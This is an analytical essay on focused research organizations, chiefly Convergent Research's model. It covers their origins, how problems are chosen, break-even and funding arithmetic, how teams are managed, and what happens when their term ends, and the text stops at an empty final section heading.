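# Focused research organizations: how they build research tools, what they have produced, and whether they suit AI alignment

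## What a focused research organization is and the gap it is meant to fill

A focused research organization (FRO) is a full-time team, usually a nonprofit, that builds one shared tool, dataset or platform whose absence holds back a field of research. It gets a fixed budget and a few years to do so. Most FROs come from Convergent Research, a US nonprofit that Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded in 2021 to find ideas for such teams, match them with funders and oversee the work. According to *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), a notice from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, Convergent had launched twelve FROs by April 2026, ten in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. They work on subjects including the wiring of the brain, the ocean's uptake of carbon, and software for checking mathematical proofs.

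Convergent Research's *About FROs* defines each word of the name. "Focused" means that the team has a time limit and works towards measurable technical results named in advance. "Research" refers to the product, which is scientific infrastructure that takes a lot of engineering to build and that others can use. "Organization" means a separate body that has its own full-time executives and runs like a start-up, not as a side project. An institute that hires twenty excellent scientists and lets each follow their own curiosity therefore falls outside the definition. Convergent Research's *Get involved*, a page of guidance for applicants, lists this plan among the common mistakes in proposals.

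Interpretability tools help researchers study what happens inside a trained AI model and why it gives the outputs it does. Alignment tools are the shared software, datasets, models and test environments for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Some people want FROs to build both kinds of tools because they think many groups need the same ones but none has much reason to maintain them for the rest. Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* lists the control of AI systems among the problems Convergent is looking into.

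### What a shared tool is worth, and who pays for it

Cheap DNA sequencing is the usual example of a tool that changed a science. Marblestone and Gamick recount that the cost of reading a million DNA bases (the chemical letters of the genetic code) fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in about two decades. Biologists now use sequencing to identify species from traces in air and water, chart which genes are active in which kinds of cell, and tailor treatments to a patient's genes. The people who developed the early machines did not foresee many of these uses.

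The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs since 2001 at the centres it funds. The steepest fall began in January 2008, when the centres replaced the older Sanger method with a new generation of machines. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's data, puts the cost of one human genome at about $95 million in 2001, about $3 million at the start of 2008, $750,000 by that October and around $500 in 2022. These figures include labour, chemicals and machines but not what the centres spent on developing better methods, so the current cost of a genome is a poor guide to what it took to bring that cost down.

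Part of what made them cheap is a public good, which is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. The human genome sequence is close to a pure case. The scientists who produced it released each part of the draft soon after they had it, and one laboratory's use of it takes nothing away from another's. The sequence also lowers everyone's costs. The machines that took over after 2008 read DNA in short fragments, many only 75 to 150 bases long, and a laboratory works out where the fragments belong by comparing them with the published sequence. Without that reference, NHGRI points out, it would have to read the same DNA more times. Every hospital and drug company that sequences a patient gains from this, but none would have paid for the reference alone, since each could hope to get it free once somebody else had paid. Markets supply too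 few public goods for this reason.

The sequencing example does not fit the case for FROs perfectly. Companies sell the machines at a profit, and Marblestone and Gamick themselves credit the fall in cost to a lucky mixture of government money, academic discovery and industrial invention. The example is good evidence that a tool can transform a field, but weaker evidence that existing institutions fail to build such tools, because they built this one.

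*A New Model for Science* (Cvitkovic, Marblestone and colleagues, 2022), a briefing for British policymakers, offers three better examples: the Neuropixels probe used in neuroscience, the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and UK Biobank, which holds genetic data and health histories for almost 500,000 people. Thousands of laboratories use them, and each cost far more to develop than anyone could have earned back by selling it to academics and young companies. All three were built anyway. Google wrote TensorFlow and gave it away because doing so served its own interests, and UK Biobank is an independent charity that was criticized at first for its unusual structure. The claimed gap consists of tools that nobody has built, which can't be cited as examples, so the case for it is mostly an argument about incentives.

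### Universities, companies and governments

A typical university laboratory consists of one professor and a changing group of doctoral students and recent graduates. Gamick told the National Academies in an interview that, to advance their careers, academic scientists must publish papers as first author, win grants in their own names and often pick projects that will set up their students to do the same. They therefore have good reason to choose problems that lead to such papers and grants. Building a prototype can lead to a paper, but turning it into a tool requires making it reliable, documenting it and supporting users outside the lab, and that work mostly does not lead to papers.

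Academic laboratories also have difficulty with staffing. Trainees leave when their training ends and take what they know with them. Gamick quoted Eric Betzig, a Nobel laureate who wants to build a demanding system for imaging live tissue, and who complained that in academia "staff turnover is high" and single-minded focus is rarely possible. She called his case extreme. A big tool also needs experienced engineers, and Convergent Research considers it hard for a university laboratory to hire many of them at industry wages. Pooling several laboratories is only a partial solution. According to Gamick, unless somebody coordinates them full time, no one takes clear responsibility and each group tends to do roughly what it would have done anyway.

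Start-ups have the teamwork that universities lack, but they need revenue. A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and, according to Cvitkovic and colleagues, typically has ten years to invest all its money and return the profits to its own investors. A company it funds therefore needs a product it can sell fairly soon, not one it gives away to every laboratory in the world.

Development of some useful devices stalls because academic laboratories cannot manufacture them and investors will not fund them yet. Cvitkovic and colleagues give the example of wearable monitors that could measure hundreds of substances in the body. Nobody can sell one until a clinical benefit is known, but finding the benefit takes a large trial, which needs devices of commercial quality in commercial quantities.

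The research departments of large companies can wait longer than a start-up can, but they still serve the company's interests. That works when those interests match the field's needs, as they did with TensorFlow. Convergent Research tells applicants that a project should be a start-up if it can be one without damaging its mission, because there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science.

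In principle, governments have neither problem, because national laboratories build large and expensive things and do not need to sell them. But Convergent argues that these laboratories respond slowly to new openings, and that starting a project inside one means winning over a large bureaucracy, which not every team with a good idea can do. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, the memo that first proposed FROs to the US government, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) observed that setting up anything of the kind then required the approval of Congress. They cited five quantum-technology centres, each with $25 million a year, which Congress had created inside the national laboratories. The government was able to build these FRO-like centres, but it needed an act of Congress to do so and had no routine process for creating one in another field.

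Megaprojects are another way to build research infrastructure. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost roughly $3 billion, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Researchers at 20 universities and research centres in six countries did the sequencing. The project tested no hypothesis, which was unusual for biomedical research at the time, and biologists had been deeply sceptical of projects that size. It finished two years early, partly because its leaders had deliberately put effort into improving the technology. Governments will fund infrastructure on this scale when enough people agree that it matters, but they rarely do. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) estimates one or two such projects in a generation.

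That leaves a middle range of projects that are too big and too dull for a university laboratory but too small to justify an international campaign. Wu described them as public goods that are "neither profitable nor publishable".

The case for this gap comes mainly from people who found FROs, fund them or lobby for them, and it rests more on their experience of trying to start such projects than on any measurement of what goes unbuilt. The incentives they describe are real, and few working scientists would dispute them. But the argument alone doesn't show how often those incentives prevent a valuable tool from being built, and how often they only delay it or cause it to be built by an unusual route, as happened with UK Biobank. Among the founders, Marblestone and Gamick think that most research does not need an FRO, and Rodriques, in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge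 FRO-style Independent Labs*, called the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of frustration with brain mapping. Marblestone joined Ed Boyden's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 and worked with two doctoral students, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne. All of them had tried to start large projects to map the brain, and according to MIT (2025), they concluded that nobody supported medium-sized engineering teams dedicated to building scientific infrastructure. Rodriques argued for a new kind of organization, "like a company, but nonprofit", in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis.

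In 2020 Marblestone took up a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington, and interviewed scientists in dozens of fields outside neuroscience. Working with Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official, he found the same gap in many of them. In their memo that September, he and Rodriques asked the next administration to create 16 FROs over four years, at a total cost of about $1 billion.

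Private donors were the first to act, and their money allowed Marblestone, Gamick and Kalil to launch Convergent in 2021. Peters's Fast Company article, *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, described Convergent as a spin-out from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The first two FROs started the same year. Payne leads one of them, E11 Bio, which works on the original problem by developing tools for mapping the brain's connections. The other, Cultivarium, helps biologists grow and engineer microbes that have so far resisted cultivation. In January 2022, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues argued in the Nature article *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* that FROs could take on the mid-scale projects that academia, venture capitalists and government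 laboratories leave alone.

### How big and how long

The proposed size of an FRO has changed slightly as the founders have gained experience. In 2020 Rodriques and Marblestone suggested $25 million to $75 million for each FRO over five to seven years. They said this was roughly ten times a typical academic grant, and close to the $55 million or so that the Allen Institute, a private research body, spent on its mouse brain atlas. By August 2022, with three FROs running, Cvitkovic and colleagues described teams of 10 to 30 employees, each with funding in the tens of millions of dollars over five to seven years. In autumn 2025 Marblestone and Gamick gave the standard as 10 to 30 full-time staff and $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years.

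Since the first proposal, the headcount has stayed the same, but the maximum budget has fallen by a third and the shortest term has dropped from five years to three. A team of 20 with $35 million for five years has $350,000 per person per year to cover salaries, rent, equipment and everything else. A standard FRO's budget is between a sixtieth and a hundred-and-fiftieth of what the Human Genome Project cost. The two British teams launched in 2026 with £7 million and £14 million from ARIA, around or below the bottom of the standard range.

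Rodriques and Marblestone wanted a time limit to prevent mission creep and to keep the organization from becoming rigid with age. Cvitkovic and colleagues added that donors give more readily when they know the requests will stop, and that founders who already have most of their money don't have to keep changing the mission to justify the organization's survival. None of these reasons requires the limit to be five years, and Rodriques has since called that figure a guideline, saying that a mission which takes three years or seven is fine. Marblestone told MIT that the success of FROs should be assessed over something closer to ten years, by which time any team on the standard term will have closed or turned into something else.

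## How a problem is chosen

Few scientists have a plan for an FRO ready. A neuroscientist may wonder why nobody can yet map every connection in a mouse's brain, but an ordinary grant does not pay for the months it would take to find out. Marblestone and Gamick found that researchers often see no point in sketching a project of this size until somebody makes a credible offer to consider it. Convergent therefore uses workshops, commissioned reports, fellowships and open calls to draw out ideas that it can then judge.

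### Road maps and the tech tree

A scientific road map is a document that describes what is blocking a field and which approaches might get past it. *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* (Marblestone, 2025) explains how to make one. The organizers bring together experts who are frustrated by their field's limits, add some newcomers, and ask everyone to speculate in a way that journal reviewers would discourage. They ask which technology would help several areas at once, what limits the field now, whether those limits can be avoided, and what the group would attempt if money and coordination were no obstacle. One person then leads the writing and combines the contributions. The participants don't have to agree, and some may not believe in the approaches the road map includes.

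Marblestone looks for topics where people agree that a goal would matter a great deal but disagree about whether anyone could reach it soon. The goal also has to be specific. "Work on Alzheimer's" is too broad to focus a group's work, whereas mapping a mouse's brain wiring for a large but reasonable sum gives people something to calculate.

The resulting documents are of several kinds. A landscape analysis lists who is working on what, to show the gaps. A technical road map starts from one measurable goal and examines every route to it, including routes nobody is trying, to find what limits each. A pipeline analysis follows a process such as drug development stage by stage to see where the time and money go. An opportunity analysis estimates what extra funding would achieve compared with what would happen without it. In 2023, Convergent Research published a road map for clinical metagenomic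 sequencing, which identifies microbes by reading all the genetic material in a patient's sample. In 2024, it published a workshop report on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air.

To decide which gaps matter most, Convergent borrows the "tech tree" from strategy games, in which simple abilities unlock more advanced ones. Finished products such as medicines and devices sit at the tips of the branches. Convergent prefers gaps near the trunk, in capabilities that many branches depend on. Marblestone asks how many other gaps would close if a given one were filled, even if that one is dull. This reasoning led Convergent to mathematics, which many sciences use, and from there to Lean, a program for checking proofs.

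Preferring tools that enable many later advances is sensible, but these tools are much easier to recognize afterwards. DNA sequencing, for example, had unforeseen uses. Estimating beforehand how many advances a tool will enable will favour tools whose uses experts can already name.

### Detecting ideas before predicting their success

Convergent adapted its search method from Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, who wrote a 2022 essay on metascience, the study of how science is organized and funded. A funder acting as a predictor estimates which of the proposals it has received will do best, while one acting as a detector looks for valuable ideas that its usual programmes would never bring in. Nielsen and Qiu call these ideas "intellectual dark matter". Matuschak's notes on the essay, *A Vision of Metascience*, list FROs as an example of detector-style funding, along with fellowships for scientists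 who want to change discipline.

Convergent's staff search across fields for bottlenecks and for ideas that might remove them. They then try to predict how a finished tool would reach its users, and they discard any project that an existing kind of institution could do. They put more weight on searching and discarding than a conventional grant panel does, which spends most of its effort on prediction. This is because Convergent wants to fill gaps, and even an excellent project doesn't fill one if a university would have carried it out anyway.

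In April 2025 Convergent Research published some of what its search turned up in the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, an online database that covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others. It links each gap to "foundational capabilities" that might fill it, and each capability to papers, proposals and groups already working on it. For instance, *Fragile Supply Chains and Lack of Backup for Critical Infrastructure* lists a toolkit for restarting essential services after a collapse and better designs for the supply chains themselves. Other entries include a home test for several infections at once and an open dataset of measured properties for millions of material samples. The map's design came from a database that the carbon-removal buyer Frontier built for its own field.

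The Gap Map is a poor guide to what Convergent Research will launch. Some entries, such as taxing revenue from AI or starting fast-grant programmes for science, are plainly not jobs for a team of engineers with a five-year budget. Convergent describes the map as neither comprehensive nor prioritized, and meant to start conversations. Selection happens later, when somebody proposes to build one of the things the map lists.

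### The tests a problem must pass

Schmidt Futures, an early backer, set out two basic conditions in *Creating Platforms for Scale*. The research must need unusual scale and coordination, and industry must be unable to profit from it quickly. Convergent's guidance and its founders' accounts add detail, and together these sources give five tests for choosing a problem.

- A tool, dataset or platform would remove the bottleneck, and many researchers outside the team would use it.
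- A team of the standard size could build it within an FRO's budget and term.
- The parts depend on one another so closely that the work needs one full-time team, and a string of separate papers and theses would not add up to it.
- No university, company or government body is likely to build it and make it widely available.
- The finished product has a plausible way to reach users and to change how they work.

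In *Science is learning from start-ups* (2023), a Clearer Thinking interview, Marblestone conceded that companies could do parts of the work of Cultivarium, which looks for recipes for growing and engineering unfamiliar microbes. Ginkgo Bioworks already sells genetic engineering as a service, mostly with a small set of familiar organisms. But a company would have to recover its investment from the recipes or from something a particular microbe makes, and Cultivarium wants every biologist to have the recipes. Whether laboratory work passes the fourth test can therefore depend on who is supposed to benefit.

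Marblestone's example from physics is an unbuilt neutron source for testing fusion reactor walls. Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that design fusion reactors. The reactions release neutrons that could ruin a reactor's walls, so at some point the whole industry will need to test wall materials under similar neutrons. Building the source would take a lot of capital and engineering, and it may never earn the returns that venture investors want. Marblestone said that anyone who wanted to start such a project would normally have a very hard time.

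The fourth test is the hardest to apply because it requires predicting what other people will do. Applicants may not know a company's private plans, and they have a strong incentive to conclude that nobody else will do the work.

### The British round

Convergent Research's partnership with ARIA is the best public example of the whole process. In early 2025, Convergent's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* invited plans costing £10 million to £14 million over three to five years. Each plan had to serve one of ARIA's chosen research areas and go beyond what ARIA's own programmes would make possible, either because they did not cover the subject or because the work needed a new organization.

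Applicants could send a short concept for comment before submitting a five-page proposal, which had to explain why the problem needed an FRO. Panels then interviewed the selected teams online for about an hour to assess technical merit and leadership, and met the finalists in person in May. The winners entered a residency from June to December, during which founders worked 20 hours a week and could each receive £20,000. They interviewed prospective users, held a road-mapping workshop for their field and turned the proposal into a detailed plan, which they had to pitch to a panel of funders.

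Nearly 100 applications came in, and five founding teams entered the residency. ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation* lists their subjects: brain connectivity in disease, software for environmental data, heat-resistant algae to protect coral, hardware for governing AI systems, and ecological monitoring that combines satellite observations with ground measurements. In April 2026 ARIA announced the two that had launched: Meridial, which works on brain connections, and Echo Labs, which works on ecosystems.

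| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | nearly 100 | |
| Teams in residence | 5 | about 1 in 20 |
| FROs launched | 2 | 2 in 5 |

About one application in fifty became an organization. Convergent had announced beforehand that it expected to fund only one or two, so the rejected applications were not necessarily bad. Founders also had to be willing to run the project full time in Britain from the second quarter of 2026, so an excellent problem could be passed over because it had no suitable founder.

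The residency's six months of planning look like a cheap way to discover that a project won't work. If each team had two paid founders, their stipends came to £200,000, about 1% of the £21 million that ARIA then awarded to the two winners. Training and staff were additional costs. Marblestone and Gamick also want funding for teams to tackle the first technical difficulties before anyone commits to a full-sized FRO.

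### A break-even sum

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the fourth test. The figures are an illustration and describe no real FRO. Suppose a tool costs C to build and saves s on every experiment that uses it. It has paid for itself after C/s experiments. The funder, however, has to decide in advance, when the tool may fail and somebody else may be about to build it anyway. If p is the chance that it works and q is the chance that nobody else would have built it, the number of experiments needed is

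N = C / (s × p × q)

If C is $30 million and s is $20,000, a tool that is certain to work and that nobody else would build must be used in 1,500 experiments to break even. If the chance that it works and the chance that nobody else would build it are both one half, it must be used in 6,000. A field that runs 1,000 such experiments a year would take six years to reach that number, and the tool would have to remain worth using throughout.

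Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, developed a fuller method for the Federation of American Scientists. They define a grant's "but for" impact as the expected value of a project with the money minus its expected value without it. They also divide the chance of success into the chance that nature allows the result at all and the chance that the proposed method achieves it. For a single result of value u, their formulas combine to give

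impact = u × P(nature) × [P(proposal) − P(other)]

where P(other) is the chance that somebody gets there by another route. This is a harsher sum than the first. If the result is possible and both the FRO and the rest of the world have an even chance of achieving it, the impact is zero, whereas the simple model still credits the FRO with a quarter of the tool's value. The two differ over what rivals do once the FRO exists. In the simple model they carry on, so the FRO adds a second chance of success. Wu and Dworkin count only the funded team's chance, which amounts to assuming that everyone else gives up.

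They tried the method on five FRO proposals in the life sciences and set P(other) at roughly zero for all five, because FROs exist to do what universities and industry are unlikely to take on. This made the reviewers' job easier, but it assumed an answer to the hardest question, which is whether someone else would do the work anyway. In the simple model, with a 50% chance of technical success, setting P(other) to zero cuts the required number of experiments from 6,000 to 3,000.

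*Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) describes the trial, in which twenty experts each reviewed one proposal. For each of two milestones, they forecast the chance of success and scored the scientific and social impact from 1 to 10, with each point representing a doubling. Many liked judging the chance of success separately from the impact, since reviewers tend to mark down the importance of projects they expect to fail. Others felt that they were guessing, mainly because the two-page proposals gave too little detail about methods. One complained that nobody had asked whether the project was worth the opportunity cost. Wu replied that comparing the final scores of all the proposals would answer this, but that is true only if the alternatives are among the proposals scored.

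The break-even model leaves out the cost of maintaining a working tool and the time and money laboratories spend learning to use it. Adding $10 million for maintenance, paid only if the tool works, raises the break-even point from 6,000 experiments to 7,000. The model also uses q to represent competition as a yes-or-no question, but often somebody else would have built the tool a few years later. In that case the FRO can take credit only for the experiments done in the meantime.

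These omissions make the model too generous, but the largest omission makes it undervalue tools that allow new experiments. An experiment that was impossible before has no earlier cost to compare, so s has no meaning for it. The model therefore works best for a tool that makes familiar work cheaper and is least useful for one that points to a new way of doing experiments or creating technology. Marblestone and Gamick consider a project worthwhile only if it at least points to such a new way.

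### Tools that could do harm

Neither calculation accounts for harm. The Federation's impact scores started at 1, so reviewers had no score for a project they expected to succeed but leave the world worse off. This omission matters more for an FRO than for most research, because a method or dataset is hard to withdraw once it is public.

Convergent attaches warnings to some entries in the Gap Map. In an entry on engineering microbes and plants to clean up polluted land, it says that someone must address the risk of their spreading. Another entry, on vaccines that could keep up with fast-mutating viruses, links to a paper on safety and security. Several entries propose safeguards, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and locks built into the machines that make it.

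A warning about misuse is weaker than a rule for rejecting proposals that risk it. The British call set requirements for relevance, impact, planning and leadership, but its published text did not mention misuse. Convergent's staff may well consider misuse in private. An outsider would want to know who can stop a proposal because of this risk and how much risk is too much, especially for projects in biology.

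### Can a small group pick the right bottlenecks?

A small nonprofit may not know 20 fields well enough to say what each of them lacks, so its staff may rely on the people they know and the subjects they like. At least three of the twelve FROs launched by April 2026 (E11 Bio, Forest Neurotech and Meridial) work on the brain, the subject the nonprofit's founders came from. A quarter is a large share for one field in 20, which is some evidence of this bias, although neuroscience may simply be short of tools, and ARIA had already chosen brain interfaces as a priority before Meridial applied.

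Convergent's defenders can reply that scientists supply the ideas and that each bet is fairly small. Marblestone told Clearer Thinking that a billion-dollar project needs near agreement across a whole field, while one costing tens of millions does not. Nielsen and Qiu, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), go further and suggest funding projects that some reviewers love and others hate, arguing that a funder should aim to back what nobody else would. If that is right, a small group with unusual taste is an advantage, provided that other small groups with different tastes also have money. At present, such groups mostly lack it. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in 2025 that they knew of no other organization dedicated to creating FROs.

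The reply is a good answer to concerns about single mistakes, which have a limited cost and duration. It is a weaker answer to concerns about a consistent bias, which would affect the whole portfolio. Marblestone and Gamick cite the choice of Lean as a hunch that succeeded. It did, but a single success that they selected from their own hunches is little evidence of how good those hunches are on average.

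The rejected proposals would be better evidence, and the British round left more than 90 of them. The number of the proposed tools that universities or companies have built by 2031 will show how often the claim that nobody else would build them was wrong. If the problems those tools were meant to solve still hold people back then, the selectors may have missed something. Wu recommends a similar exercise for government agencies, in which reviewers record forecasts that do not affect the decision and officials later compare them with what happened. Checking proposals this way would be slow, and a dozen launches is a small sample. Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, a response to Nielsen and Qiu, identifies this difficulty of experimenting and comparing alternatives as the main obstacle to improving scientific institutions.

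Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* announces that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on 1 December 2026 and become an adviser. The next few choices of problem may provide another test of the method, by showing how far it works without its main author in charge.

The other objection is that the size of the task is uncertain. Marblestone and Gamick, drawing on Convergent's own survey, estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities call for something like an FRO. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025), which first appeared in October 2024, contains the basis for an earlier version of the estimate. It supposes 20 crucial fields with "a few bottlenecks each", which makes about 100. Both numbers are round guesses, and an organization that raises money to fill gaps has an interest in finding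 many of them. The total also depends on how finely one divides the subject, since "better tools for mapping the brain" could be one gap or six.

Marblestone and Gamick describe this as early work. The British call modestly supports their estimate, because nearly 100 teams applied from one country for a restricted list of subjects. But a team can apply without having found a real gap, and several teams may have applied to fill the same one. The true figure hardly matters for Convergent's next few launches, since even 25 gaps, a quarter of the lower estimate, would be twice the number of organizations it has launched so far. A government planning a permanent programme would need a much more precise figure, because filling 100 to 200 gaps at $20 million to $50 million each would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion.

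## How the team is run, and what happens when its time is up

The founders of E11 Bio spent most of a year planning their brain-mapping project. They had to work out which proteins would label neurons, how to make the neurons produce them, and which microscopes and chemistry could read the labels. Once an FRO is funded, its founders also have to hire and manage up to 30 people, which few scientists learn to do in graduate school.

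### Founders, staff and pay

In 2023 Marblestone told Clearer Thinking that every FRO then running had a chief executive or director who answered to the funders for its results. Some of these leaders are scientists, who may have a chief operating officer to help carry out the plan. Others come from operations or have a mixed background. FRO leaders have less power than their counterparts in start-ups, where the founders own shares and may control the company. Nobody owns shares in a nonprofit, and the FROs that Convergent Research launches are its subsidiaries.

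FROs borrow working methods from start-ups, such as fast and precise hiring, structured meetings and close project management. Their founders choose staff by working out which engineers and project managers the finished product requires, whereas in a university laboratory each doctoral student needs a separate thesis. E11 Bio, for example, needs specialists in biochemistry, microscopy, automation and software.

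FROs pay competitive salaries but can't offer shares. Marblestone and Gamick admit that FROs have to work hard to compete with large technology companies for some senior jobs. The budget explains much of the difficulty, since wages have to come out of about $350,000 per person per year. Marblestone and Gamick still conclude that attracting talent "is not an obstacle for this kind of research", citing recruits who have chaired university departments, led large projects at other institutes or helped to found corporate laboratories. But these examples don't show how many people turned down jobs or which posts stayed empty.

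Recruits also worry about what they will do afterwards. A scientist who spends five years building a tool may come out with too few papers to get a university post. Marblestone's answer is to plan for each person's next step. Someone who wants to return to academia can write a paper as first author, while an engineer on the same project can skip it. Others can start a company, join an existing one or move to another FRO. He conceded that this limits the choice of subject, because an obscure area of geology may have no industry for the staff to move into. Convergent Research's guidance to applicants adds that if an FRO goes well, its staff will probably be the world's experts in any field or industry that grows out of it. This is reasonable, but if an FRO goes badly, its staff may have too few papers for a university post and no new industry to join.

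Management has caused more trouble than recruitment. According to Marblestone and Gamick, some founders struggle to make important decisions quickly, to release results before they feel perfect, or to manage a growing, changing team. They now recommend that FRO leaders have executive coaches and hire experienced managers and technical leads from industry early. Convergent has also begun to train founders in groups, as it did in the British residency, so they can learn from one another.

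### Mission control

After an FRO launches, Convergent's staff provide some of its personnel services, help transfer technology, deal with funders on the team's behalf and sit on the FRO's board. They also introduce the team to suppliers and specialists Convergent already knows. Each FRO also has a scientific advisory board and recruits an "impact committee" of experts, who advise it and make introductions to help the product reach users.

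Convergent can also refuse to develop a proposed FRO that it considers dangerous. Its staff consult experts about particular dangers and have turned down three or four proposals because of the risks to society. Convergent has not published the standard it applied.

Because the money comes from outside donors, Convergent influences a running project mainly as its parent organization and through its seats on the board. Marblestone and Gamick say Convergent uses this position to hold teams to their most important milestones, help them argue for a change of plan, and guide changes in the executive team or long-term strategy.

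These duties can conflict. Convergent has to tell donors frankly when a project is failing, but it also has to explain to them, on the team's behalf, why a new plan deserves more time. It hopes to raise money for future FROs from the same donors, which gives it some reason to prefer the more hopeful account. Marblestone and Gamick recommend a "culture of optimism" for getting through difficult changes. Optimism is good for morale but probably makes it harder to decide to stop a project.

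There is still a good case for an organization in this position, because few foundations employ people who can tell whether a disappointing experiment in protein chemistry is a routine setback or a fatal one. Convergent's staff have followed about a dozen of these projects and can compare them. A donor who wants an impartial opinion could also pay for an outside review, which would cost little compared with a budget of $20 million or more.

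### From fixed targets to a moving plan

Many early FRO proposals modeled their milestones on those of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts for the end of a project and for points along the way. E11 Bio began with such a plan. Marblestone said in 2023 that it would face a review two to two and a half years in on measures such as how large a piece of brain it could image and whether the circuits were visible.

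Marblestone and Gamick later moved away from this approach. They found it hard to predict the right milestones years ahead and concluded that people learn most from their own failures. The usual measures of a start-up's progress, such as users, revenue or a new round of investment, did not help much either, because a team still building a research tool may have none of these to show for several years.

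They now advise FRO leaders to set goals at several levels. The top level is a "North Star", a clearly stated final aim that stays the same, with targets for the effect on the field. E11 Bio's aim, for example, is to cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold. Go/no-go points test whether the project's premise holds, and a bad result can justify ending the project early. Intermediate milestones are specific but open to revision, and a team that misses one may switch to another approach. The most detailed goals cover a single quarter and can be as ordinary as onboarding a new laboratory manager or rerunning a set of samples. Teams revise their near-term goals several times a year.

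The new system lets a team change its plan as it learns. A plan written before the first experiment is partly guesswork, and a team bound to it may keep working toward a target that no longer matters. Suppose a contract requires images of one cubic millimetre of brain by the third year. The team could meet the target with images too poor to trace a single connection, or miss it because it spent the year developing a better label that would make every later image useful. A funder who looked only at the target would reward the poor images over the more useful work on the label.

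Changing goals makes it harder for funders to hold the team to account, because from outside, a goal the team wisely dropped looks much like one it failed to reach. Convergent tells donors who join an existing project with $1 million or more that they can often make the gift depend on "adequate progress". That condition is much vaguer when the team can revise its targets than when they are fixed. Convergent's definition of an FRO still calls for external reviews and measurable results named in advance. That is consistent with the newer advice if only the near-term goals change. But Marblestone and Gamick also let the intermediate goals change, and they describe helping teams through major changes of long-term strategy, which may leave only the final aim fixed.

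A funder could recover much of the lost accountability with little extra work. The team would keep the original plan on file and record when and why it changes. Somebody outside both the team and Convergent would set the test for each go/no-go point in advance and judge the result. This would let the team change its methods while preventing it from quietly lowering the standard that decides whether the project continues.

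An FRO is also harder to stop than a programme on the DARPA model. Such a programme coordinates teams at existing universities and companies, so if a manager drops one part of the work, the other teams can carry on, and most of the people who did that part still have an employer. An FRO is a single organization with a single project, so everyone there loses their job if it stops. This gives the staff, who know most about whether the premise has failed, the strongest reason to hope it hasn't.

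### Three destinations

Convergent asks founders to consider from the start what will happen when their organization's time is up. Marblestone and Gamick name the options after internet domains: ".org" for a permanent foundation, ".gov" for a public good that the state supports, and ".com" for a business. A project can combine these, and the choice depends on which kind of organization can get the technology to the most users.

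Where an FRO's work should go next depends largely on the product. A foundation suits open-source software, which many people can use at little extra cost and volunteers can help maintain. A brain-mapping method may be worth most to a government that is funding a whole-brain map and can use the method for it. A scientific instrument usually needs a company to make it, repair it and stock parts. An FRO can also become a nonprofit that charges for its services.

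All of these routes depend on someone outside the FRO. A foundation must keep finding donors, and a government programme needs officials who will put it in a budget. A company's richest customers may want something quite different from what researchers need. Marblestone and Gamick therefore treat the search for users as part of the technical work. They warn that proving a method works is not enough to get it widely used. An FRO can save time by working with a group that already has an audience. \[C\]Worthy, an FRO that models how the ocean takes up carbon, joined with the climate-data nonprofit CarbonPlan to package and distribute its models.

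Convergent's one general safeguard for the commercial route is that academics and nonprofits keep the right to use an FRO's inventions in research without charge, whatever a company does with them. This is useful for methods and software, which a laboratory can copy. It is less useful for a device, because the laboratory still needs a working machine. As Convergent words it, the promise also covers only what the FRO itself invented, so a company could charge researchers for an improved version.

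### Should it end at all?

The founders first argued that a time limit would keep the mission narrow and the requests to donors finite. In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, Marblestone added that a permanent institute costs several times as much as a project. He also argued that permanence shifts staff's attention to who will direct the institute, how they can get tenure and where the next grant will come from. A closing date gives staff a reason to hurry and to be clear about what they are building.

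A team of 20 with $35 million for five years spends an average of $7 million a year. Funding the same team permanently would take an endowment of about $175 million, assuming 4% of it is spent each year. That is enough to fund five FROs.

One objection is that tools need maintenance long after five years. Programmers have to update software when the systems it depends on change, datasets need corrections, and instruments break. If nobody does this work, laboratories that built their research on a tool may be worse off than if they had chosen a less ambitious one that someone would maintain. Cautious scientists may also refuse to adopt a tool from an organization that has announced it will close.

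Marblestone replies that maintaining a tool takes far fewer people than building it. Once a team has finished the expensive part of an open-source program, a much smaller foundation can maintain it while most of the engineers move on. A successful brain-mapping team might begin by selling maps to other researchers, and could grow into a permanent institute if it became the main source of such data. He accepts permanence when a project has earned it, but objects to funding it in advance for every project.

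That is a good reply, but upkeep is still expensive. Three people at the same $350,000 each would cost about $1 million a year, or about $10 million over ten years. An endowment to pay them permanently would need about $26 million, three quarters of what the tool cost to build. A donor who pays only for the five years of building leaves these costs to others, and few donors like to pay to maintain something with another donor's name on it.

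The objection therefore seems weak against the time limit itself but fairly strong against a budget that ends on the same day. Its strength depends on how much upkeep the product needs. A finished set of measurements may need little more than storage, whereas the proof-checking program Lean needs skilled programmers for as long as mathematicians use it. An FRO's founders could estimate the cost of upkeep at the start and ask their donors to reserve that money and release it only if the tool works and people use it.

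### The endings so far

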